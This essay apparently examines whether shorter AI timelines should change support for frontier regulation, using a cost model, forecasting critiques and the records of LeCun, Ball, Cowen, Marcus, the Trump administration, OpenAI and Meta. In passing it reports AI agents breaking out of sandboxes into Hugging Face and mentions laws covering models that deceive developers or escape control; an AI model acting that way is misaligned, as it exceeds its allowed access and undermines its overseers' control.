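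A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare disasters are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

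In the model, this objection greatly weakens any estimate of π, the chance that the danger is real. The 10% used above is only an illustration, and no method can show that it shouldn't be 1% or 40%. The objection weakens estimates of the arrival date less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones, and that forecasters who predicted earlier milestones accurately deserve more trust on later ones. A 20% chance is also large enough to test against experience, given enough similar forecasts.

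But arrival forecasts rest on judgment too. One of the three forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thought the group's model was too confident that AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by January 2030, and lowered the probability from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Ord's milestone is even harder to score because it has no clear boundary. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that hikers can see clearly from below, but once the mist thickens around them, they can't agree on when they entered it.

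Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defended assigning probabilities to events that have never happened before. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus, where she worked, put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasts were useful, but they covered only a few months, when troops were visibly gathering, so they are weak evidence that anyone can foresee AI in 2038.

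Hickman is more convincing when she points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event. A legislature that refuses to use any probability estimate still has to decide whether to regulate, and if it waits, it is betting that the evidence will arrive before rules are needed.

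Legislators can at least prefer rules for which the exact value of *a* doesn't matter much. With the other figures unchanged, a rule that costs 1 is worth adopting now if *a* is above about 7%, while one that costs 6 is worth adopting now only if *a* is above 51%. People who disagree about whether *a* is 10% or 40% should still agree that the first rule is worth adopting now and the second isn't.

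### What an asteroid can teach about "speculative" risks

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does terrible harm by acting against its developer's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and that further observation could resolve this uncertainty. For example, in early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2% chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on its path, so the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected only what astronomers had yet to measure. Further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of nuclear war within ten years is different because the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet, so more observation would not remove most of the uncertainty.

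"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if it might actually be zero and research could show that it is. The paper puts catastrophic misalignment in this category because the risk depends on testable assumptions about how AI systems work and how organizations use them. If that is right, governments should fund the research before they restrict anyone.

This is good advice if the research will finish before the harm could occur. Astronomers ruled out a collision with YR4 within weeks, seven years before the possible impact, and they knew the date to the day. The chance that harm would come before the evidence was practically zero, and under the model, waiting is better in such cases. Misalignment researchers have no known deadline and may need to study systems that companies haven't built yet.

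### Rules that make things worse

Defining *H* as the loss a rule would prevent assumes that the rule helps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can be sure even whether a policy will help or harm. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies could stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make society more fragile and leave only those companies' employees with the access that deep safety research requires.

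If a rule makes a catastrophe more likely, *H* is negative and no probability of early arrival can justify it. A higher probability makes the rule worse, because it is then more likely to be in force when the catastrophe could happen. Uncertainty about whether a rule helps or harms weakens the case for it almost as much. Suppose the rule that costs 2, with *a* at 17%, might either prevent a loss of 100 or cause an additional loss of 100. The legislature would have to be about 94% sure that the rule helps before acting now became the better choice.

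Ord gives American limits on selling advanced chips to China as an example of a rule that suits an early arrival but could backfire if the arrival is late. The limits may slow Chinese AI companies for a few years, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had thirteen years to do so. Ord says the White House knew this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. He advises people who take long timelines seriously to be wary of measures fitted closely to today's companies and technology.

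Some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favor may do badly on the same test. They want governments to promote competition, including by encouraging open models, but they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If the early arrival to which Ord gives a one-in-five chance did happen, encouraging open models might turn out to have made things worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection rests on the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection would hold even if the forecasts were excellent. They add that AI restrictions burden some people more than others. A government that banned open models would have to justify the sacrifice to the businesses and researchers who rely on them, and a forecaster's 20% estimate would be a weak justification. They also see no way to quantify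 the harm of breaking the principle, so *c* would always leave it out.

This is a serious objection to licensing and bans. It applies less clearly to companies that expose other people to danger, who also have a claim to freedom and have not agreed to the risk. It is a weak objection to disclosure, because someone who thinks Ord's forecast is absurd can still think the public should know how a company tests its most capable products.

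### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A related worry is that this reasoning could justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is tiny, because the possible reward is infinite. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss because it also prevents every future life, then even the smallest chance of it outweighs any finite loss. In the model, if *H* grows without limit, acting now is the right choice for every rule that might help, however expensive the rule and however small *a* is. Evidence then no longer affects the decision, and anyone can justify such a rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

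A 20% chance is different because people make ordinary plans around such odds, and evidence can shift the odds enough to change the decision, as the tables show. However, 20% is Ord's estimate of the chance that transformative AI *arrives* within five years. The chance that waiting leads to disaster is much smaller. With π at 10% and *a* at 17%, it is 1.7%, slightly less than the early estimate for asteroid YR4. Astronomers responded to that estimate by making more observations, and no one launched a rocket to deflect the asteroid.

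The case for early rules also depends on the size of the possible loss. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Multiplying 1.7% by eight billion lives gives 136 million expected deaths, and the burden of almost any rule would look small beside that. Supporters of early rules can avoid this problem by checking whether a rule would still be worthwhile if the loss were limited to a more familiar kind of harm.

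California's law counts $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which is a convenient limit. With *a* at 17%, acting now is the better choice in the model if the rule would prevent a loss at least 44 times its cost. A rule certain to prevent a billion-dollar disaster could therefore cost up to about $23 million. If it would prevent only one such disaster in ten, it could cost about $2.3 million, a small sum when spread across the largest AI companies. A disclosure law might pass this test, but a strict licensing system would need to prevent far more than $1 billion in damage.

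### Which rules the reply supports

The reply is strongest for rules that cost little, are easy to undo and help officials notice danger sooner. On Ord's spread, the reporting rule from the earlier example, which costs 0.5, is still worth adopting. If it lowers *a* from 17% to 6%, adopting it and postponing the heavier rule has an expected cost of 1.95. Waiting with no rule has an expected cost of 2.4, and adopting the heavier rule at once costs 3.

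SB 53 is largely a rule of this kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it "very light-touch". Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. By default, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they use only internally, so officials may learn about a system before its public release.

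Some of the amendments that made the law less burdensome also made it less useful as a hedge. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Now the legislature has to make every change, which delays each update. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so a company that loses control of a model has to report it as one only if someone dies or is injured, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law may therefore not require companies to report near misses that hurt nobody, which are the kind of evidence legislators most need if they are waiting to decide on further rules.

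People can support such rules without accepting Ord's probabilities. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team also call for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems, and for more technical expertise inside government. They say these measures make sense on any timeline. An agency that already has engineers and working definitions can also write a stricter rule faster than one that has to start by hiring.

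The chance of early arrival matters more for rules of moderate cost, such as mandatory testing before release. Someone with Kokotajlo's spread might want to adopt such a rule immediately, while someone with Ord's might prefer to prepare it and wait. A legislature could also pass the rule now and have it take effect only when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Most of the lead time would then have passed before the rule was needed, and companies would spend little if models took decades to reach that level. The difficulty is defining a level that officials can measure.

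A ban is much harder to justify in this way. If a ban or long pause now means a loss of 30 units in the model, the expected loss from waiting is only 9.5, even on Kokotajlo's spread with a one-year law. Acting now is better only if the chance that the danger is real rises from 10% to about 32%, or about 33% on Ord's spread. The two figures are close because delay triples the loss from a ban, making a late ban almost as bad as the disaster itself. If delay increased that loss by less, the arrival date would matter more, but the danger would have to be even more likely to justify acting now. Someone who wants a ban is relying mainly on a belief about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and a one-in-five chance of early arrival doesn't support that belief.

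## Skeptics who shortened their estimates and still opposed regulation

In the model, a person who moves from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's should be more willing to adopt some rules now. So people who oppose frontier regulation because they think powerful AI is far off should oppose the rules less once they expect it sooner. Those who shorten their estimate and oppose the same rules just as firmly probably had another reason all along.

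A change of estimate can be too small to matter, however. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived yet. If *m* is the number of years until their median date, then:

chance of arrival within four years = 1 − 2^(−4/*m*)

The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before and again assumes that harm follows arrival at once.

| Median arrival | Chance within four years | Rule costing 2 | Rule costing 3 | Rule costing 6 |
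|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years away | 7% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 15 years away | 17% | Act now | Wait | Wait |
| 7 years away | 33% | Act now | Act now | Wait |

Someone who moves from the first row to the second has brought their estimate forward by 25 years, which gives them a reason to accept only the lightest rule. A skeptic who shortens an estimate and still opposes a demanding bill may therefore be consistent, so the test works only if it covers the same kind of rule before and after the estimate changed.

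What the person is estimating also matters. In December 2022 Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had become known for long timelines after offering to bet against people with short ones, moved his median for transformative AI to 2047. In his post, *Updating my AI timelines*, he counted AI as transformative once it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year or has an effect of similar significance. He thought AI could probably be dangerous well before that. One reason for the change was that he had expected regulation to delay transformative AI by about 20 years and now expected three to ten. His date was still later partly because he expected governments to regulate AI, so citing 2047 as an argument against regulation would be circular. He leaned toward a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or basic errors in his approach. Barnett predicted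 regulation in the post but didn't argue for or against it, so the post can't show whether someone who shortens their estimate will still oppose regulation.

### LeCun's moving decade

Yann LeCun has opposed frontier rules for years, but he may have shortened his estimate less than some reports suggest. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a record of a talk he gave that July, he thought human-level AI "could be achieved within 5-10 years". He was more cautious in the transcript, saying that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". Five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path", a much earlier milestone than reaching human-level AI. He said even that could take ten years or more, and probably would, because the work is almost always harder than researchers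 expect.

Sixteen months earlier he had sounded more skeptical. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he said the necessary research would take "at least a decade and probably much more". At least a decade from March 2024 means 2034 or later, and "possibly within the next decade", said in July 2025, means possibly by the middle of 2035. These ranges overlap, so a person who had expected early 2035 all along could have said both.

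LeCun's earliest date has also moved later. In July 2025 he said the field could be on a good path by 2030 at the earliest. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University he again allowed about five years, which moves the date to 2031. He also told Fridman that human-level AI would not be an event and that no single scale can measure intelligence, so it is unclear what would have to happen for him to say that AI had reached that level.

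His statements on regulation from the same occasions have changed even less:

| When | On timing | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "At least a decade and probably much more" | Safe AI requires better AI, with no specific provisions for safety |
| July 2025 | "Possibly within the next decade", but probably longer | Government approval makes sense for AI in medicine and cars, but chatbots carry little risk of major harm |
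| UN keynote, 2026 | "Much longer" than two or three years | Limiting access to AI would be like limiting the printing press in the 15th century |

*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces LeCun's keynote in full. In it, LeCun called restrictions on access "medieval obscurantism" and said some people in industry and academia had greatly overstated the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons. He also promoted Project Tapestry, an effort he helped start in which countries and companies would train an open model together. Each would keep its own data and send the others only the parameters learned from it.

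When LeCun attacked SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, he talked about open models, not AI timelines. On July 12 he posted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). In August The Nation quoted him predicting that Meta would be fine without open models but AI startups "will just die".

LeCun's opposition reflects a worry about power. On all three occasions in the table, he said that AI assistants would supply most of the information people see, and that it would be dangerous for a few companies to control them. In 2024 he called this "a much bigger danger than everything else". A long timeline does not strengthen this argument. If assistants will handle nearly everything people read within five years rather than thirty, the danger he describes is closer, and a law that discourages open models does more harm. A shorter estimate should therefore make LeCun more opposed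 to such a law.

LeCun does need some claim about the pace of AI to dismiss the opposite worry, that open models are too dangerous to release, but he relies on the claim that progress will be gradual, which is compatible with a short timeline. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that LeCun argued in Seoul that October against slowing AI down. He said AI advances step by step in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take control. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. The article does not report who he thinks should set those standards.

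The same month, Fortune asked him about recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said the agents had done what people asked of them. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right, but safety rules usually exist because some companies fail to prevent preventable accidents, just as building codes require fire exits because some owners would not otherwise provide them.

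LeCun's estimate has hardly changed, so he neither passes nor fails the test. By March 2024, he already held both a long timeline and a separate objection to restricting open models.

### Dean Ball and the two California bills

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, did change his expectations. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, and he explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

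He began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text came out, under the title "California's effort to strangle AI". Amendments softened his opposition, and by the end he was only "moderately opposed". He still thought the liability provisions were premature and that a threshold based on training computation would become outdated. He was also less sure than the bill's supporters exactly what the catastrophic risks were.

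About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman mathematical reasoning, at least, was "well within sight". He told 80,000 Hours that this changed things significantly. He later supported SB 53, even though it kept the computation threshold he had tried to get removed.

This is the best evidence in these records that a new view of AI's progress can soften someone's opposition, but it is weakened by the fact that the bill also changed. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices, while SB 1047 would have made them liable for certain harms. Ball also credited better understanding between him and the people behind SB 1047, and changes in thinking unrelated to AI's abilities. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, more than two weeks before Governor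 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Ball had time to endorse the original bill. He did not describe doing so, and he said that little had been lost with the veto, since no catastrophe had occurred that the bill would have prevented.

In the interview, recorded on September 24, 2025, he put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He thought AI was on course to reach a general form of it in five to ten years, or a little longer. He also said that stronger versions of existing models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the computer-checked proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude came fourteen months later.

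Ball defines superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than people at every kind of mental work, which is less powerful than the kind many people fear. He doubts that it could solve every problem by thinking alone, because some require access to the physical world, and equipment takes a long time to replace. The United States, for example, does not plan to retire some of its nuclear submarines until the 2050s. Ball gave no comparable probability in 2024, so the claim that his estimate shortened depends on his own later account.

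Yet in the same interview Ball described most proposals for regulating AI as premature. His reason was that people are "so far away from being able to understand the shape of the problem", not that powerful AI was still far off. He gave the example of AI that keeps learning on the job. Developers might achieve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, in which case governing it would be much like governing today's models. Or they might find a way for the model to rewrite its own parameters as it works, which would pose quite different risks. Ball did not want legislators to assume either approach.

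Ball was happy for governments to act early when they can describe the problem. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most of the world's communications. Nobody had built one when he spoke, but mathematicians understood the threat so well that the federal government already had standards for encryption that would resist it. He considered this a good example of proactive government and thought parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar. Ball is therefore willing to regulate for a machine that does not exist, which LeCun treats as hopeless in his comparison with jet airliners. Ball objects to writing rules while nobody can say what the machine will do.

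Ball said he would bet his own money on his view of the future but would not base laws on it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that governments might act too late if they waited until the risk was clear, and that rules adopted a little early could be tested and improved. He also compared Ball to a doctor who recommends one treatment to a patient but would choose another for himself. Ball answered that a policy affecting many people requires more confidence than an investment, and that being 60% or 70% sure was not enough. He distrusts his own intuitions and fears that a mistaken rule would lock society into a bad arrangement.

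With a median seven years away, which is within Ball's range for general superintelligence, the rule that costs 3 is worth adopting in the model. To reject that rule, Ball has to disagree with one of the other numbers, and he does, because he thinks the chance of a model going rogue and deciding to harm people is "quite low". He gave no figure, but if the chance of serious danger is 2% instead of 10%, the rule costing 3 should wait, while a reporting rule that costs 0.5 is still worth adopting now. That is close to Ball's position, though it probably understates his concern, since he takes misuse more seriously than rogue AI. He made fun of the idea that victims of an engineered pandemic could simply sue the terrorists, and said AI companies have some responsibility to reduce such risks.

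In mid-2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures. Shortly before starting, he recorded an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, whose show notes describe him as bullish on states as laboratories for AI policy. He praised the transparency provisions that California, New York and Illinois now share and the spread of independent organizations that verify companies' claims. But federal control alarmed him. The government had set up a voluntary program for testing models before release, run mainly by intelligence agencies under standards it planned to keep secret. Ball feared that officials would use secret rules to judge models the public had never heard of.

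He also said that the most important decisions would increasingly concern models that companies use internally, including to improve AI, and that rules triggered by a public release would miss them. He expected self-improvement to be continuous rather than sudden but wanted to "measure twice and cut once". He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission announce in advance that it would not treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as an illegal cartel, an idea few people would spend time on if they thought powerful AI was decades away.

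When he gave this interview, Ball was about to join a new employer with a large financial interest in these questions. He said he would remain free to publish his own views. He supported SB 53 well before he announced the job, so the job is a poor explanation for that change.

### Tyler Cowen and the AGI that had already arrived

In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he considered OpenAI's new o3 model to be AGI, which cut his timeline to zero. Four months later he published *David Sacks is correct*, which consists mostly of a post by Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks argued that the "Doomer narratives," in which one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, had failed. Instead, he wrote, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing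 its own strengths. Cowen added that he was quite pleased with OpenAI's GPT-5, but that it made extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian, look less likely.

Cowen's two posts are consistent because he set a low threshold for AGI. A model can answer questions well enough to impress an economist without being able to improve itself or escape human control. Someone who calls such a model AGI has not predicted anything that would justify catastrophic-risk rules, and may take the lack of disaster since its release as a reason to worry less.

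There is less evidence of Cowen's views on regulation. His post on Sacks is about forecasts and does not discuss any bill, although Sacks wrote that the most likely dystopia was a marriage of corporate and state power. In July 2026 Cowen signed "We Must Act Now", which called for guardrails but did not name any. His signature suggests that he does not oppose all government action on AI, but it is little evidence of whether he would support a law like SB 53. Sacks had also warned that the situation could change. His argument was strongest while no company was pulling ahead and AI was doing little to speed up its own development. By late 2026 the second condition was much less certain.

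### Gary Marcus, a skeptic who wants an agency

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disagrees with these skeptics on both timelines and regulation. He thinks AGI is not close, and since testifying to the Senate in May 2023 he has urged the United States to create an agency for AI.

Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term and probably not this decade. He was responding to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 decision to push back his forecast, which Kokotajlo has since partly reversed. Marcus complained that the country had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a fantasy. He called scenarios like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise astonishing amounts of money. He wanted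 people to reconsider what to do "given more realistic timelines", but he did not conclude that the government could leave AI companies alone.

A person can expect advanced AI to take a long time and still support a regulatory agency, because the agency could also deal with the unreliable AI that companies are already selling. For someone like Marcus, the weaknesses of current models are a reason to supervise them.

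In September 2026, however, he opposed Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence. His opposition also fits his timeline, since the ban mainly targets systems he thinks are far off, but it is weak evidence that the timeline was his reason. People who expect superintelligence soon have also objected to the ban's breadth and its prison terms.

The dates in these records overlap considerably. Marcus says AGI will probably not come before 2030. Ball's estimate of five to ten years, counted from September 2025, gives a range of 2030 to 2035. LeCun said human-level AI might arrive by mid-2035 but thought it would probably take longer. They describe somewhat different systems, Ball's being the most demanding, but all three could accept a forecast of 2034 without contradicting anything they have said. Disagreement about dates therefore can't explain much of the difference between their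 policy positions. Marcus wants a federal agency, Ball wants disclosure laws and independent verification, and LeCun mostly wants governments to leave open models alone.

### What kept the opposition in place

One explanation is that long timelines were never the skeptics' real reason for opposing regulation. This fits LeCun's opposition to SB 1047 fairly well, because his objection about open models doesn't depend on his forecast. It fits his broader dismissal of AI risk less well. In September 2024 VentureBeat described him as consistently arguing that fears of existential threats were premature and potentially harmful to open research. Evidence that powerful AI was close would weaken the claim that these fears are premature, but not the claim that they could harm open research. LeCun would then have to argue that open models were worth the danger, whereas now he can say there is hardly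 any danger to weigh against them.

Another possibility is that the skeptics switched to other arguments against regulation once long timelines became harder to defend. This doesn't fit LeCun, who was already calling concentrated power the biggest danger when he thought human-level AI was at least ten years away. Ball seems to fit better at first, since his early articles emphasized innovation and he now talks much more about the danger of the government or a few companies controlling AI.

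Ball told Wiblin that he entered the field partly because he feared concentrated power. He had wanted to defend open models because they might keep AI companies from becoming too powerful. In public he mostly argued that open models were good for innovation and helped the technology spread, because those arguments made sense to people at the time. He believed them too, but they were not what motivated him.

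The whole test relies on public statements, which is a problem because people choose arguments partly for their audience. A skeptic may tell a legislator "it's too early" because it sounds moderate, when the real objection is a distrust of government that the legislator doesn't share. When the argument about timing stops persuading people, the skeptic replaces it, and an observer may think the skeptic has found a new reason. Ball's account has a different weakness, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

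The remaining explanation is that shorter estimates do change minds, but only about light rules. Ball's move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting SB 53 is the best example, and it is what one would expect from the table for someone whose estimate shortens while their view of the danger stays much the same. On this reading, he is not inconsistent in accepting short timelines and still rejecting licensing. Opponents of regulation would also be wrong to cite him as proof that timelines don't matter, because he says that a jump in AI's abilities helped change his mind about what California should do.

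The last of the three explanations has the most direct support, but that support comes from one person's account of his own change of mind. LeCun's record supports the first explanation, though only for rules that restrict open models. Cowen's record has too little evidence to favor any of the three.

These cases are a poor basis for generalizing, because their unusual combination of views made them easy to find. A famous skeptic who expects superintelligence and still opposes most regulation is interesting enough to invite on a podcast. A list like this leaves out people who changed both views, at least one of whom is even more famous. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2024, according to VentureBeat, he endorsed a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. A few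 more examples like Hinton would make an equally convincing case that the timeline matters a great deal.

To find out how common each pattern is, researchers would have to survey a large group of people every year, asking when they expect AI to reach a fixed level of ability and whether they support a particular bill whose text never changes. They could then see whether people who shortened their estimates became more supportive of the bill than those who did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already answers timeline questions at regular intervals.

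## Why opponents of regulation cite both near and distant AI

LeCun, Ball and Marcus each argue from one estimate of AI timelines at a time. Governments and companies speak through many people, and some of these institutions have opposed regulation both on the grounds that powerful AI is not coming soon and on the grounds that it is coming soon. The White House is the clearest example.

### The Trump administration

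In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation might kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. When an interviewer asked him that May about pausing AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He seemed to have *AI 2027* in mind, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong that quotes the exchange, concludes that if the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it failed completely.

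Three months later, in the August 2025 post that Tyler Cowen shared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, played down the technology. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. But he was still thinking about China. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he wrote that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race".

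Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that month, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, replied that Krishnan's claim is reasonable if "imminent" means within about a year, but objected that officials were using this narrow claim to make policy as if AGI were decades away. Even Gary Marcus, who had just attacked the hype in the New York Times, put AGI only eight to 15 years off.

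In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, and Marcus describes Krishnan as furious at having been misled. Krishnan had less reason to be angry than that suggests, because *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the "most likely" year for fully autonomous coding, and some of its authors expected it later. A delay of a few years also comes nowhere near putting powerful AI decades away, and Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier again in 2026.

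If the administration had opposed regulation because it thought AGI was near and China might get there first, a later expected date should have made it a little less worried. But in January 2026 Sacks still warned an audience at Davos that a "fit of pessimism" was leading Western countries to overregulate, and that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race" (Bove 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

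Anthropic's Mythos model moved the administration toward oversight, at least briefly. In the spring of 2026, it proved so good at exploiting software flaws that officials began discussing a formal government review of new models before release. President Trump had revoked a similar Biden-era requirement on the first day of his second term. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, Platformer reports. On May 22, Fortune published *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), whose headline adds that much of Trump's own movement favors regulation. Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving, without giving a reason (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026).

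In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, which he said would from then on be officially called "super intelligence" (Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also said he would not stifle something that was going to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Trump was renaming existing AI rather than making a forecast. Still, in thirteen months the administration had gone from calling AGI overhyped to calling AI superintelligent, and it opposed binding rules on developers both times.

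### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company wrote to Scott Wiener opposing SB 1047, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and that AI policy should come from the federal government. A month later, six days before Governor Newsom's veto, Altman published an essay saying that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

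The pattern continued in 2025. In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In May he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", and in June he wrote that "the takeoff has started". By August he was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). The same month, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by keeping federal or European safety commitments.

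Altman doesn't seem to have told legislators that powerful AI was far off. He expected it fairly soon both when he proposed licensing in 2023 and when he opposed mandatory approval in 2025, so something other than his timeline must have changed.

Two leaders at Meta gave different AI forecasts in July 2025. LeCun said human-level AI would probably take more than ten years, while Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". On July 18 of that year, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In 2024, Meta's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. Neither objection depends on when advanced AI will arrive, so LeCun and Zuckerberg could both agree with the company's position.

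Zuckerberg's timeline makes it harder for Meta to argue, as LeCun could, that open models were safe partly because nothing dangerous was close. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

### OpenAI's policy paper and the Security Council

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, proposing public wealth funds, shorter workweeks, auditing, incident reporting and limits on some government uses of AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called it a real improvement on the company's earlier documents. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's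 RAISE Act. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who said the proposals were too ambitious to happen on their own and amounted to cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* accuses the company of proposing ideas it had helped defeat in California.

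The paper did not please opponents of regulation either. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised its deregulatory parts and rejected the rest as central planning and redistribution. Nicastro and OpenAI's critics on the other side were reading the same forecast of superintelligence, but it did not resolve their disagreement.

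On September 23, 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei wanted countries to agree on common standards for testing models (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both had also released new models since first calling for "pacing the frontier" about a week earlier.

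Sacks, who had left his White House job in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers, had already replied to that call. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes posts in which he told the two companies that if they did not want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. But he said they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption, which he thought would let them form a cartel, and for a government approval process that would take precedence over product liability. He told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic".

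This version of Sacks's case depends very little on a forecast of AI timelines, because cartels are as objectionable in 2060 as in 2027. His preference for liability also puts him at odds with Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its liability rules.

### "Do not regulate", whatever the date

Put together, the two arguments look like this:

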